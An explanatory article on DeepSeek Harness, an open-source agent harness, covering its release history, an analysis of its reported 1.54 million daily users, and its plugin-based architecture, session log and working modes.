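# DeepSeek Harness and its 1.54 million daily users

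## What is DeepSeek Harness?

DeepSeek Harness is a free, open-source program that lets an AI model carry out tasks on a computer. The model can read the files in a folder, fill in a spreadsheet, write and run code, or search the web, and it can work through many steps without a person typing each instruction. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released the program on August 13, 2026, as a tool for developers, and added a desktop app at the end of September. The best-known similar programs are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which people use mainly for programming. DeepSeek intends Harness for a wider range of work, and its own examples include slide decks and sales reports as well as software.

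### Models, harnesses and agents

Suppose someone has a folder of twelve spreadsheets, one for each month's sales, and wants a one-page summary of the year.

The reading and writing is done by a model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce a fitting continuation of whatever text it receives. The model handles text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words, and providers measure and bill its use by the token. Most large models run in data centres, not on the user's machine, so other programs use an API (application programming interface) to send them requests and receive replies over the internet. DeepSeek sells access to its models through its official API.

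A model alone cannot do the job, because text is all it takes in and all it gives out. It has no way to open the folder. The user could paste the spreadsheets into a chat window one after another and copy the answer into a document, and plenty of people work that way. A harness does this fetching and carrying automatically. It is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and a loop to work in. With the sales folder, the loop goes roughly like this:

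1. The harness sends the model the user's request, together with a list of the tools on offer: list a folder, read a file, run a script and so on.
2. The model's first reply is not a summary. It is a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names one of the tools and the folder to use it on.
3. The harness checks that the user's settings allow this, lists the folder, and sends the result back to the model along with everything that came before.
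4. The next reply may call for January's file, or for a script that adds up all twelve. The harness runs it and returns the output, or the error message if the script fails.
5. This goes on until a reply contains no more tool calls, only a message that the summary is ready. By then the document is sitting in the folder.

An agent is a model that works through a task like this in many steps, using tools. 凌 (2026), in *Harness正式浮出水面，DeepSeek不再只做模型*, describes DeepSeek's formula, Agent = Model + Harness, as the team's guiding idea. DeepSeek has also called the model "the soul of an agent", with the harness as the part that keeps it working in real surroundings. Modular's *Agent harnesses* points out that there is no clear line between harnesses and agent frameworks (kits for building agents), or between harnesses and finished products. DeepSeek Harness is partly a framework and partly a product.

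In the week before the release, Composio, a company that makes tools for agents, tried to measure how much the second term in the formula matters. 凤凰网科技's *黑鲸出水，DeepSeek下半场开始* (2026) gives the results. Composio connected DeepSeek's V4-Flash to eight harnesses and gave each the same thirty tasks in real applications such as Gmail, Slack and Google Calendar. Each run could last up to fifteen minutes and succeeded only if it passed every check. The best harness, Pi Agent, completed twenty tasks, and the worst, OpenCode, completed fourteen. Across all eight harnesses, 129 of the 240 runs succeeded.

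Composio set out to show that harnesses matter. Each harness attempted each task only once, so luck may explain much of the gap between twenty and fourteen. The differences in cost are harder to attribute to chance. Claude Code, Codex and a third harness, DeepAgents, each completed sixteen tasks, at an estimated $0.195, $0.081 and $0.045 per success. All three used the same model, yet the most expensive cost more than four times as much as the cheapest.

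### DeepSeek and the Harness team

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, made its name with the programming model DeepSeek-Coder, the reasoning model R1, and the V4 series that it sells today. It publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that others can run the models on their own machines. It also charges for access through its official API. Until this year, it left building a harness to others. A programmer who wanted V4 to work on a project could connect it to Claude Code, a competitor's product.

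The first public sign of a change came in May 2026, when a DeepSeek engineer, Deli Chen, posted openings in Beijing for a product manager and a research and development engineer, as the Korean outlet Digital Today reported. The project was then called Code Harness, and the outlet described it as a coding tool to compete with Claude Code and Codex. Candidates for the product manager job needed practical experience with both and with several other agents. DeepSeek later dropped "Code" from the name, and the product spread well beyond programming.

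Cui Tianyi leads the team. He studied computer science at Zhejiang University, spent nine years at the trading firm Jane Street and joined DeepSeek in March 2026. The commentator 凌 emphasizes his trading background because trading systems, like software that runs agents, have to run reliably, recover from errors and leave a full record of what they did. This is 凌's interpretation, not DeepSeek's account of the appointment, but it fits the product, which keeps a detailed log of every run.

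In late June Cui wrote on social media that his department was new, had large goals and was badly short of people. He said he was interviewing every day and posting small job ads on every platform he could. On August 1 he put out a worldwide call for testers. He favoured developers who had already worked on open-source harnesses, and required applicants to send their code-hosting account and samples of their work. Ten days later the Chinese press spotted a newly registered WeChat account for the "DeepSeek Harness team", and the program came out two days after that.

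### Releases since August

DeepSeek released version 0.1 on the evening of August 13, alongside the final version of its new model, V4 Pro. The release was a developer preview, an unfinished version for people who build such software. In its announcement, DeepSeek called it only a starting point, with many details still to polish and core parts that would change quickly. TechNode's *Against Claude Cowork, DeepSeek opens its open-source Harness to developers* (2026) relayed a warning that an update might break what users had built on an earlier version.

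Getting started took some technical confidence. A user had to install Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and then type a command into a terminal. Harness ran on the user's own machine and opened as a page in the browser. According to Kanaries' *How to Use DeepSeek Harness*, the user then pasted in an API key (the code that identifies a paying customer to a model provider), chose a folder, and gave the agent a first task. Even so, within two weeks the project had more than 196,000 stars on GitHub, the site where DeepSeek publishes the code. A star is a bookmark that takes one click to add, so the number suggests curiosity more than use.

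DeepSeek published the Harness code under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive licences in common use. Anyone, including a rival company, may use, copy, change, rename, share or sell the software without asking or paying DeepSeek, even as part of a closed-source commercial product. They must keep the copyright notice and licence text with it, and they get no warranty. The licence covers only the program and does not give anyone free use of the models that DeepSeek runs in its data centres.

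Version 0.1.5, released in September, added file uploads, previews in a side panel and adjustments for a newer model, V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek releases Harness 0.1.5 with V4.1 Flash support* (2026). Download links for a desktop app then leaked onto social media before DeepSeek had announced it, and people argued over whether the app was genuine. According to 机器之心's *DeepSeek Harness出桌面版了！*, a GitHub user settled the matter by inspecting the installer and finding that it carried a digital signature from DeepSeek's Hangzhou company and that Apple had checked it.

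The official release followed on September 29 as version 0.2, with installers for macOS and Windows, so users no longer needed Node.js or a terminal. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek Harness v0.2预览版发布* (2026) reported that DeepSeek still described Harness as early-stage and wanted to improve security and add long-term memory of a user's preferences, control of web browsers and other graphical programs, phone access, and collaboration between users. DeepSeek's product page now describes Harness as a public preview open to anyone in the world. The desktop app is available for Macs with Apple chips and for 64-bit Windows. There is no Linux app, but the browser version runs on any system with Node.js.

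On November 3 the team posted v0.2.2-alpha.3, a test version without a desktop installer. Most of its changes are for programmers (毕, 2026, *DeepSeek“逢崩必更”，Harness又发新版了*). A new screen gathers the changes an agent has made to a project, and the user can select a few lines, comment on them and send them back to the agent to try again. An optional tool lets the agent add, edit, move and delete several files in one step. The browser version is also easier to use on a phone, though there is still no separate phone app.

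### What a user sees and can do

When users first open the desktop app, they log in with a DeepSeek account or enter an API key, and pick a folder as the workspace. They also say what kind of work they have in mind, such as programming or office tasks and research, and choose one of four working modes. The standard mode suits most jobs. The app then looks much like a chatbot, with a box for typing requests and a list of past sessions at the side, but the agent can also change the contents of the folder.

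Office work is the most accessible use. A user can hand over documents, spreadsheets or PDF files and ask for a tidy-up, an analysis, charts or slides. The sample sessions on DeepSeek's Chinese product page include a slide deck of third-quarter figures, a list of topics for the next day's review meeting, and a sales report that needs extra columns comparing each period with the previous one and with the same period a year earlier. Files appear in the conversation as the agent produces them. According to 智东西's *DeepSeek Harness装上桌面*, the user can preview them in a side panel, ask for changes, or finish the work by hand in another program.

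For programmers, the agent can explore an existing project, fix bugs, add features and run tests, and the side panel shows the code before and after each change. For research, it can search for information, cross-check sources and give references. It can also run slow jobs, such as running a script over many files, while the user checks its progress.

Harness can run scheduled tasks without the user present. In DeepSeek's example, someone asks for a summary of the week's project notes every Friday at 17:00 Beijing time, and Harness sets up a recurring task to produce it. Users have to switch this function on themselves. DeepSeek labels it experimental, along with voice input and agent teams, in which several agents share one task list.

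Nearly all of these functions are plugins, separate pieces of software that add or replace a function without changing Harness's source code. Users can install plugins that others have written, or describe what they want and have the agent write one. In DeepSeek's demonstration, the agent takes five minutes and 24 seconds to build, install and test a small floating timer for work sessions and breaks.

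### Free software, paid models

Harness is free, but users usually have to pay for the model behind it. Amplifying's *DeepSeek Harness*, an entry in an index of coding agents, lists the price as "$0 + model usage", meaning that the model's provider bills the user at its own rates. The day before the release, 凌 predicted that Harness would move customers from paying for tokens to paying for results, such as a repaired bug, but this had not happened by November.

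Users can choose a provider other than DeepSeek. They can connect Anthropic's Claude models, OpenAI's GPT models, models from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai, or any other service that accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's or Anthropic's API. If someone used DeepSeek's program with a competitor's model to summarise the sales folder, DeepSeek would earn nothing.

On the evening of November 5, DeepSeek published its first user figures for Harness. *DeepSeek Harness* (杨, 2026) reports the company's figures of 1.54 million daily active users as of November 4 and about 92 trillion tokens a day, both counting only people who use the official API. Harness also had about 35,000 third-party plugins. DeepSeek said it would build an official marketplace where authors can publish plugins and users can find and install them, and that it was preparing a support programme for plugin authors.

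## What does the figure of 1.54 million count, and how fast did it grow?

The figure of 1.54 million counts daily active users on November 4, 2026, and includes only users of the official API. The Harness team published it on its WeChat account on the evening of November 5, and 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek Harness 官宣日活达154万，日消耗92 万亿Token*, reported it that night for the business news service Yicai. DeepSeek repeated the figure on X on November 8. Bloomberg reported it from that post, and Deccan Chronicle carried Bloomberg's story as *DeepSeek’s AI Agent Platform Hits 1.54 Million Daily Users* (2026). The headlines of November 9 therefore refer to the November 4 count.

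Daily active users are the distinct people who use a product on a given day. Someone who starts ten tasks on a Wednesday counts once in that day's total, and someone who opens Harness only on Fridays isn't counted in it. The total number of people who use Harness is therefore probably well above 1.54 million, but the reports of the announcement give no weekly or monthly figure. If Harness had 1.54 million users on each day of a week, the weekly total could range from 1.54 million, if the same people came back every day, to 10.8 million, if each person came only once.

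Amplifying's index of coding agents marks DeepSeek's own figures as company-reported and not independently audited. That is normal for numbers of this kind, and there is no particular reason to think these are false. But readers have to rely on DeepSeek's half-sentence definition of a daily user.

### Whom the count includes

The figure counts only people whose copy of Harness sends its requests to DeepSeek's own servers. It excludes people who chat with DeepSeek's phone app and programmers who pay for the official API but reach it through a different harness, such as OpenCode. It also excludes people who run Harness with one of Anthropic's Claude models.

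The designer's case matters most, because Harness works with so many other companies' models. But even people who use DeepSeek's own models can go uncounted, because DeepSeek publishes the weights and other companies can run the models. The Italian technology firm noze read the Harness code three days after the release and found, in *DeepSeek Harness: plugins, core and capability seams*, that users can change where the program sends its requests. A bank that didn't want its documents to leave the building could run DeepSeek's current model, V4.1 Flash, on its own machines and give Harness to a thousand employees without adding anyone to the 1.54 million. Few individuals could do the same, because the download is about 510 gigabytes (Yotta Labs, 2026).

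Considering only the choice of model, 1.54 million is therefore a minimum for the number of daily users. It is hard to say how much higher the true number is. Setting up one's own model takes some effort, whereas the harness connects to DeepSeek's API by default and the desktop app offers a DeepSeek login when it first opens. Most people keep the default settings, so the uncounted users, who set up their own model, are probably the minority.

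The restriction probably exists because requests to the official API arrive at DeepSeek's servers, where the company can count them. If someone connects Claude, the requests go from that person's computer to Anthropic. Bloomberg similarly described the count as the number of users who connect to DeepSeek's own servers.

It is less clear whether DeepSeek counts a "user" as a person, an account or an API key. If it counts keys, the figure could overstate the number of people, because a programmer with separate keys for work and private projects might count twice. It could also understate it, because an office of thirty people who share a key might count once. The announcement doesn't give enough information to tell which error is larger. An account would be the natural unit for people who log in to the desktop app, but that is a guess.

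Scheduled tasks can also raise the count, because they send requests to the model whether or not anyone is at the computer. If DeepSeek counts a user as active whenever a request arrives, a person who set up a daily task in October and then forgot about it would still be a daily active user in November. A long job that runs from 11 p.m. to 2 a.m. would make its owner active on two days. The effect is probably small for now, since scheduling is still an experimental option, but it would grow if more people used it. For agents in general, being counted as active is becoming a less reliable sign that a person was present.

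It is also unclear from the half-sentence how DeepSeek recognizes a request as coming from Harness. The licence lets anyone alter and rename the program, so a company could build its own product on it, and the 1.54 million may or may not include that product's customers.

### A single day or a seven-day average?

Along with the November figure, DeepSeek gave two earlier ones, 271,000 for September 30 and 429,000 for October 7. Reports differ on the period each figure covers. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Harness Releases DAU Data for First Time, Topping 1.5 Million* treats all three as figures for the weeks ending on the dates given. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, in *DeepSeek Harness首次披露* (2026), calls the September figure a seven-day daily average but the November figure one for November 4 alone.

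All three figures are more likely to be seven-day averages than single-day counts. Both 刘 and 杨 give DeepSeek's wording as simply "as of November 4", so "single day" looks like 钛媒体's own addition. It would also be odd to present growth by starting from an average and ending with a single day's count. The dates fit a weekly series, since September 30, October 7 and November 4 were all Wednesdays, but this is weak evidence because a company comparing single days would sensibly choose the same weekday too.

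Companies often average daily users over seven days because people use a work tool more on some days than others, so a Wednesday figure would typically be higher than a Sunday one. When use grows this fast, the average is also lower than the figure for the last day of the week, because fewer people used the tool on the earlier days. At the growth rate worked out below, and ignoring the weekend dip, the last day is about 15% above the average.

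If 钛媒体 is right and 1.54 million was one day's total, the comparable weekly average would have been about 1.33 million, which is 4.9 times the September figure rather than 5.7 times. If Yicai Global is right, Harness may have had more than 1.7 million users on November 4 itself. Either way, the weekly average was at least about five times the September figure.

### The rate of growth

On the seven-day reading, the published series looks like this:

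| Week ending | Average daily users | Change since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| September 30 | 271,000 | |
| October 7 | 429,000 | up 58% in one week |
| November 4 | 1,540,000 | up 259% in four weeks |

Harness's daily users grew from 271,000 to 1,540,000 in five weeks, a factor of about 5.7. The fifth root of that factor is about 1.415, so the number of daily users grew by an average of about 41% a week, doubling about every two weeks.

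That is an average, though. Growth was 58% in the first week and then averaged about 38% a week over the next four. The published figures don't show how the number of users changed from week to week between October 7 and November 4. It could have risen from 429,000 to 1.54 million by growing 38% every week or by adding a constant 278,000 users a week. In the second case, growth had slowed to 22% by the final week.

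Daily users would reach about 25 million by December 30 if they kept doubling every two weeks, but fewer than 4 million if Harness kept adding 278,000 a week. Neither number is a forecast, and a doubling time of two weeks cannot last long. A later figure would help show which pattern is closer to the actual growth, but none has turned up. The November 25 copy of Amplifying's index still listed the November 4 figure as the latest.

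Reports of the November announcement, which Yicai Global described as DeepSeek's first release of user data, also contain no daily-user figure from before the last week of September. Harness came out on August 13, so it took about seven weeks to reach 271,000 daily users, an average gain of some 40,000 a week. Over the following five weeks it added about 254,000 a week. Growth clearly sped up at some point, but the figures are consistent with a slow early climb, hardly any use until late September, or a rush of curious developers in August followed by a slump.

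Some press coverage gave the wrong period for the growth. *DeepSeek Harness active users quadruple as plugin ecosystem expands* (Chang, 2026) reported that the number of users had more than quadrupled in less than three months. Growth of 5.7-fold is more than a quadrupling, but "less than three months" is the time since the release in August, and there is no August figure to compare with. Quadrupling in twelve weeks would mean doubling every six weeks, which is three times as long as Harness took. "More than quadrupled" may come from misreading the 468% increase, which is equivalent to 5.7-fold growth, as growth to more than four times the original number.

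DoNews' *DeepSeek Harness日活达154万，插件生态超3.5万个* (2026), a short item labeled as written by an AI model, reports an increase of 545% since the desktop release. If the percentage refers to users, the starting point would be about 239,000. This is possible, because the average for a week ending a day or two before September 30 could well have been lower than 271,000. The percentage may instead refer to tokens, which come right before it in the Chinese sentence. Either way, it does not match the published series.

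凤凰网's *DeepSeek Harness日活154万、日均92万亿token，要靠插件生态叫板硅谷* (2026) correctly reports growth of nearly six times in a little over a month. 刘 is also right that Harness added more than a million daily users in a month, whether the count starts from September 30 or October 7.

### What GitHub stars and downloads add

There are few official figures for Harness. Anyone can look up two other numbers, but both are misleading as counts of users.

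GitHub star counts are available from the first day. According to i-SCOOP's *deepseek harness turns every part of an agent runtime*, the project passed 33,000 stars within hours of its release. On August 16, just under 71 hours after DeepSeek created the public repository, noze recorded 124,089 stars on GitHub's counter. The total exceeded 196,000 within two weeks, and Amplifying reported 277,376 in November.

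GitHub stars grew in almost the opposite pattern to users. Harness collected about 45% of its November total in the first three days and about 70% in the first two weeks. From late August to early November it gained only around 81,000 more, while daily users rose by almost 1.3 million in the last five weeks of that period. This makes sense given who gives stars. A developer who reads about an interesting release may star it that day and never install it. An office worker who downloads the desktop app in October to tidy up spreadsheets has no reason to visit GitHub and probably has no account there. Stars also remain unless someone removes them, so the total still includes people who starred Harness in August and lost interest in September.

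Downloads are a closer measure of use. The browser version of Harness is distributed through npm, the public registry for JavaScript software, which publishes download counts for every package. Amplifying recorded 826,548 downloads in the week to November 8, or about 118,000 a day. That is about a thirteenth of the daily users DeepSeek reported, but downloads and daily users are different measures, so the figures don't contradict each other.

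A person who installed Harness once in September and has used it every day since adds nothing to the November download count. A company whose test system sets up a fresh machine for every run may add hundreds of downloads in a day that nobody uses. A new version also makes people download again, and the team had posted one on November 3. Amplifying notes that the counter leaves out copies from caches and mirrors (servers that keep a local copy of the registry, which are popular in China), as well as every other way to install the program. The desktop app's installers, for example, come straight from DeepSeek's website.

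The download figures can't be used to measure growth either. Amplifying gives 827,000 for the latest week, the highest week and the four-week average, so its record seems to contain only one week.

Harness has 15.7% of the stars that Amplifying counts across the coding agents it follows, but only 1.4% of the npm downloads. Desktop app installs, which npm doesn't count, explain part of this gap, though other agents also have uncounted channels. Still, Harness's share of stars is about eleven times its share of downloads, so a famous repository is not necessarily a widely used program.

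A third check is possible for some coding agents, which sign the changes they make to public projects, so outsiders can count the signatures. Harness makes its changes under the developer's own name and leaves no such signature. Amplifying notes that this hides Harness's output but doesn't mean the output is small. No public source can therefore confirm or refute the figure of 1.54 million.

### Why the number rose in October

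Several things may have contributed to DeepSeek's growth. They did not all happen at the same time, so comparing their dates with the growth gives a rough test of each.

The desktop app best explains the growth. It came out on September 29 and removed the technical setup that must have kept most office workers away. In the following week, average daily users rose by 58%, the fastest growth in the series. If the figure of 271,000 is a seven-day average, it mostly reflects use before the release, although Bloomberg placed it right after the release, which makes it sound like a result of the new app. The week ran from September 24 to September 30, and the app was officially out on only two of those days. Nearly all of the app's effect would therefore fall in the five weeks of growth that followed.

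This doesn't prove that the app caused the growth. A breakdown of users between the desktop and browser versions would nearly settle the question, but the reports don't include one. It is also a little surprising that growth stayed so fast for so long. An easier installer should bring in people who had been waiting for one, and then the effect should fade. If Harness was still growing by 20 or 30% a week in November, people must also have been hearing about it elsewhere, perhaps from colleagues who had started in the first week of October.

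New models are a less likely explanation for the jump in the first week of October. DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1 Flash on September 10, two weeks before the published series begins, and presented it as better and cheaper to run than its larger predecessor, V4 Pro. The model may have helped Harness reach 271,000, and it surely gave the desktop app's first users a better experience than an older model would have, but its release cannot by itself explain a jump that came weeks later.

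An improved version of the model followed on October 17. Yotta Labs reports that the model's score on DeepSWE, a test of programming work, rose from 74.2 to 77.0. The gain is modest, and someone who uses Harness for sales reports might not notice it. If the new version did bring in many users, growth should have sped up after October 17, but nobody outside DeepSeek can check this because no figures were published between October 7 and November 4.

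Better models could also raise the count without bringing anyone new to Harness. Suppose someone ran the program with a Claude model in September and switched to V4.1 Flash in October. DeepSeek would count this person as a new daily user, even though they already used Harness. How often this happened is unknown, but some of the growth in the count may not reflect growth in the use of Harness.

Price has the same problem with dates, and it is also unclear whether prices fell. DeepSeek described the rates that took effect with V4.1 Flash on September 10 as a cut. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) lists them as $0.15 per million tokens of new input and $0.60 per million tokens of output off-peak, and double that at peak times. On August 16, noze had found rates of $0.14 and $0.28 for the previous Flash model. By that comparison, the price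 of output had more than doubled even off-peak. The new model's input was cheaper than V4 Pro's ($0.435) at all hours, but its output was cheaper than V4 Pro's ($0.87) only off-peak. DeepSeek may have been comparing the new rates with V4 Pro's, or with a price list that took effect after August 16.

Whatever the comparison, the price change came too early to explain why the number of users took off when it did. DeepSeek had also planned to send all V4 Pro requests to the new model and charge the new model's rates, which would have changed many customers' bills overnight, but it reversed this on September 14, according to Yotta Labs. The October version of V4.1 Flash cost the same as the September one. Cheap tokens probably still matter a good deal to people deciding whether to let an agent run for hours.

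Harness had its fastest percentage growth in the second week of the table, which was China's National Day holiday (October 1 to 7), even though use of an office tool would normally fall when offices are closed. Perhaps people used the free days to try the new app, or perhaps the app's effect was strong enough to hide a dip. Some of the later rise from 429,000 to 1.54 million may also be people going back to work. Comparing September 30 with November 4 avoids this problem, though not perfectly, because the Mid-Autumn Festival on September 25 took a working day out of the first week too. A lost Friday and a week of holiday can shift the weekly rates by a few points, but they can't account for a 5.7-fold increase.

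The last possible explanation is the lack of competition at home. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its products in mainland China. OpenAI cut off API access from there in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership wherever they are based. Some people get around such rules, but a Chinese company that wants an agent for its whole staff will look for a domestic one. This may explain much of why Harness had so many potential users. It doesn't explain the timing well, because the restrictions were already in place when Harness came out in August, and the reports of the announcement don't mention any tightening in October. The reports also don't say how many of the 1.54 million users are in China.

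## How does Harness work inside?

When someone sends a request, Harness repeats a short cycle until the model's reply contains no tool calls. In a small sample session on DeepSeek's product page, the workspace contains two text files, nav-a.md and nav-b.md. The user tells the agent to run a command that prints NAVIGATION_OK, read both files, and then reply with the word FIRST_DONE. A larger task, such as summarizing a year's sales, goes through the same stages many more times.

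### One request from start to finish

In Harness, a turn is everything between a user's message and the agent's final reply. A turn consists of steps, each of which is one request to the model, together with any tool calls in the model's response and their results.

The turn begins when Harness writes the user's message to the session log. Harness then assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive. This includes the system prompt (standing instructions for the whole session), descriptions of the available tools, and everything that has happened in the session so far. Harness also adds a note with the workspace rules, a snapshot of the environment and a list of skills. A skill is a set of written instructions for one kind of work, such as making slides. The list gives only each skill's name, location and a short description, and the model can load the full text if the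 task needs it.

A plugin called a model adapter converts the context into the chosen provider's format and sends it, by default to DeepSeek's official API. In the sample, the reply contains a sentence about the plan and three tool calls. One is for the shell, the program that runs typed commands, and the other two read the files.

Before Harness carries out a tool call, the call passes a checkpoint where plugins can inspect or reject it. A company could, for example, add a plugin that blocks any command involving the payroll folder. The approval setting determines whether a person has to confirm the action, and a separate sandbox setting determines which files and networks the action can reach. The sample session uses the "workspace write" setting, under which the agent can change files in its workspace and Harness can pause for the user's approval. Another setting, danger-full-access, removes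 both the sandbox and the approval prompts.

The shell command in the sample then ran in 34 milliseconds. At a second checkpoint after each tool call, a plugin could, for instance, remove a password from the output before the model receives it. Harness writes the results to the session log, which ends the first step.

For the second step, Harness assembles the context again with the three results added and sends all of it to the model. The model keeps no memory of the first request, so the second must include everything it needs. This repetition is a large part of why agents use so many tokens. The model replies FIRST_DONE, with no tool calls, and Harness ends the turn. If the user writes again, the next turn starts with this one in its context.

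The file that drives the loop has only 515 lines, including blank lines and comments, according to Dai's *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* (2026). The rest of the program supplies what the loop uses.

### The session log

The session log contains everything the model receives and produces, including system prompts, reasoning, tool calls, results, and any text plugins add to the context. Harness adds entries to the log but never changes or removes them.

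Harness uses its log as working data, building the context for each request from it. Many other programs keep their logs separate from their working data, so they continue running even if the log misses something. Dai found that the Harness code also checks, while it runs, that the log is complete enough to reconstruct anything the model saw. For example, if a plugin adds a reminder to the context, the reminder must also be in the log.

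Long tasks make this rule harder to keep. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (a million tokens for DeepSeek's V4 models), so a harness eventually has to shorten the history. Some harnesses overwrite the old messages with a summary. Harness instead adds a log entry with text that replaces the old messages in later requests. The original messages stay in the log.

The same log lets users resume, search, replay or fork a session. Forking starts a second session from the first one's history, so users can try a different instruction without losing the original attempt. The log also lets them open a single tool call, in what DeepSeek calls the Trajectory view, and see its input, output, start time and duration. If the program crashes in the middle of a turn, Harness marks that turn as closed and carries on from what it had recorded, but it does not continue if the middle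 of the log is damaged.

### "Everything is a plugin"

DeepSeek built Harness on Cordis, an older open-source framework that loads and unloads plugins and tracks the dependencies between them. Plugins provide the functions for calling a model and reading files, which Cordis lacks, as well as the tools, storage, sandbox, interface and even the agent loop. In the desktop app's plugin manager, the agent loop appears in the same list as voice input.

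InfoQ's *The Open-Sourcing of DeepSeek Harness Opens the Door* (2026) calls this a micro-kernel architecture, a term from operating systems for a very small core that leaves most work to separate parts. On launch day, the Chinese outlet 机器之心 counted more than 230 packages in the code. It compared Harness to an enormous pegboard and an ordinary agent to a preassembled computer.

The plugins work together through services, which are named jobs that one plugin does and other plugins can use. In the sample session, the tool that reads nav-a.md gets the file through a file service, so it works the same way whether the file is on the user's laptop or on a remote server. A developer can make every file tool use a new location by replacing the plugin behind that service, without rewriting the tools.

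DeepSeek says developers can swap or extend any capability this way, but in August its documentation marked fewer than half of the project's services as meant for extension. Three days after the release, noze went through the table of 56 services and found 26 marked as "seams", where DeepSeek intends outsiders to attach their own work. The connection to models is one of these, and it came with several alternative plugins from the start. Another 29 services were "core", including the session log and the registry of tools. Plugins provide the core services too, so a determined developer could replace them, but DeepSeek doesn't present them as places to build. The proportion may have changed since, and noze expected some core services to become seams.

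The remaining service is the agent loop, which DeepSeek labels a "bundle". noze found it in four lines near the end of a 451-line configuration file, whereas many agent frameworks build the loop into their central code. A developer who wants a second model to check every result before the agent goes on can write that loop as a plugin and change the configuration entry to use it. Harness applies a user's changes as a layer on top of the standard configuration.

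This flexibility depends on the connections between plugins staying the same, but DeepSeek has said they will keep changing during the preview. InfoQ therefore expects adoption to depend partly on how well DeepSeek maintains them.

### How Cordis removes a plugin

Adding a plugin to a running program is fairly easy, but removing one is harder because it may have opened connections, started timers and added buttons, and other plugins may rely on it. The usual solution is to restart the program.

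*A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability* (Shi, Zhang and Cui, 2026) sets out the theory behind Cordis's alternative. Cui Tianyi, one of its authors, leads the Harness team. The paper's example of the problem is Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing code. Of its 100 most-installed extensions, 87 contain code that the program can't unload separately, so removing any one of them means restarting the process that runs them all. Only seven of the 100 declare that they depend on another extension that isn't built in. The paper attributes this to the program's design, in which extensions attach to a fixed set of points in the program itself and rarely need one another. The program also gives them no safe, structured way to depend on each other.

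A restart is a nuisance for a programmer, but it would be worse for an agent that keeps modifying its own harness. Each change would interrupt the agent's other work, and a faulty change could disable the process needed to repair it.

Cordis therefore aims to guarantee two things. The first, temporal composability, is that removing a plugin undoes the changes it made to the running program. The second, spatial composability, is that plugins declare what they need, and Cordis starts and stops them as those things become available or unavailable.

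*Software that can unmake itself*, an online explainer of the paper, illustrates both guarantees with two plugins. One opens a connection to a database and offers it as a service. The other produces a report every minute and declares that it needs a database. If the user installs the report plugin first, it simply waits. Once the database plugin is running, Cordis starts the report plugin too. If the user then removes the database plugin, this happens:

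1. Cordis stops offering the database to plugins that aren't already using it.
2. It deactivates the report plugin, which stops its timer. The database is still open at this point, so the report plugin can save its last piece of work.
3. Cordis undoes what the database plugin did, starting with the most recent action and ending by closing the connection.

If the user later installs a different database plugin, Cordis restarts the report plugin with the new connection while the rest of Harness keeps running.

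When a plugin's action f changes the program's state from s to f(s), the plugin has to supply an undo action g such that g(f(s)) ≃ s. The symbol ≃ means that no operation available to the plugins can tell the two states apart. For example, a reopened connection may have a new internal number, as long as no plugin can compare it with the old one.

For each plugin, Cordis stores one combined undo action, U, which at first does nothing. After every action, it replaces U with U ∘ g, where g undoes that action. U ∘ g means "do g, then do the old U". After three actions, U is g₁ ∘ g₂ ∘ g₃, so the third action is undone first. To remove the plugin, Cordis runs U.

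Undoing actions in reverse order is enough for one plugin, but users can remove plugins in any order. The guarantee therefore also requires that different plugins' actions don't interfere. Two plugins can each add a button without a problem. But if one plugin turns a white window blue and another then turns it green, removing the first would turn the window white again and erase the second plugin's change.

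Cordis has other limits. It can't check that an undo action works, so it relies on the plugin's author to get it right. It can close a connection but can't unsend an email. If two plugins each need the other, neither starts. Cordis also can't track changes a plugin makes without going through it, so its guarantees don't protect against malicious plugins.

Shi and colleagues prove their results for a mathematical model of the system. Their practical evidence is Koishi, a chatbot framework with more than 4,000 community plugins. Koishi shows that many people can write plugins for Cordis, though it runs on the previous version. The paper doesn't measure how much Cordis slows a program down or how much work it saves.

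### The four modes

Because tools and loops are plugins, Harness can offer different combinations of them as modes. Standard mode has the full set of tools.

In code mode, the model writes a short program that makes many tool calls. To add up twelve monthly spreadsheets in standard mode, the agent might read January's file, then wait for the model's next reply before reading February's. In code mode, one program can go through all twelve with fewer calls to the model. But the model has to plan for what might be in the files before it has seen them. If March has its columns in a different order, the program may fail or, worse, add up the wrong column.

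Minimal mode has only a shell and a file editor. DeepSeek intends it for testing models, since a test with the full set of tools measures the harness along with the model.

Creator mode is for changing Harness itself. The agent can inspect the running program, try out a new plugin in memory, and combine plugins into new modes. DeepSeek demonstrated this mode with the timer plugin that took five minutes and 24 seconds. The agent first loaded a skill with instructions for writing Cordis plugins. It then looked through the running interface for a place to put the timer and chose a layer that floats above the whole window. It wrote two files, one of 35 lines and one of 638, and installed the plugin. Finally, it changed a few lines and ran a command to check that the timer was working.

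The change after installation is interesting because the agent could revise a plugin that was already in the program. The timer is still an easy case because it depends on little else and anyone can see whether it works, and DeepSeek chose the example. A plugin that changes how the agent handles files would be a much better test, and a mistake in it would be harder to notice.

### What Harness has in common with other harnesses

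Much of Harness's design is similar to what other teams have built. In August 2026, Dai read the code of Harness and two other open harnesses, DeepAgents and Pi. DeepAgents, from LangChain, gives developers a large set of ready-made functions. Pi, from Earendil Works, started from the opposite idea, with four tools and a basic prompt of about 300 tokens. Composio's test that month had also included both.

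Dai found five features in all three:

| Feature | DeepAgents | Pi | DeepSeek Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small or borrowed agent loop | Uses the loop of another LangChain product | 796 lines | 515 lines, replaceable |
| A session record that keeps the history | Keeps old messages when it summarises, but rewrites some during recovery | Adds entries without deleting old ones | Adds entries, and checks that the log covers everything the model saw |
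| Models' peculiarities stored as data | Profiles for different models | A large catalogue | Adapter settings, plus checks while running |
| Details supplied only when needed | A list of skills | Tools with instruction files | Short descriptions, plus a note of each plugin's token cost |
| Defined places for extensions | Three kinds of add-on | Events and registries | Services |

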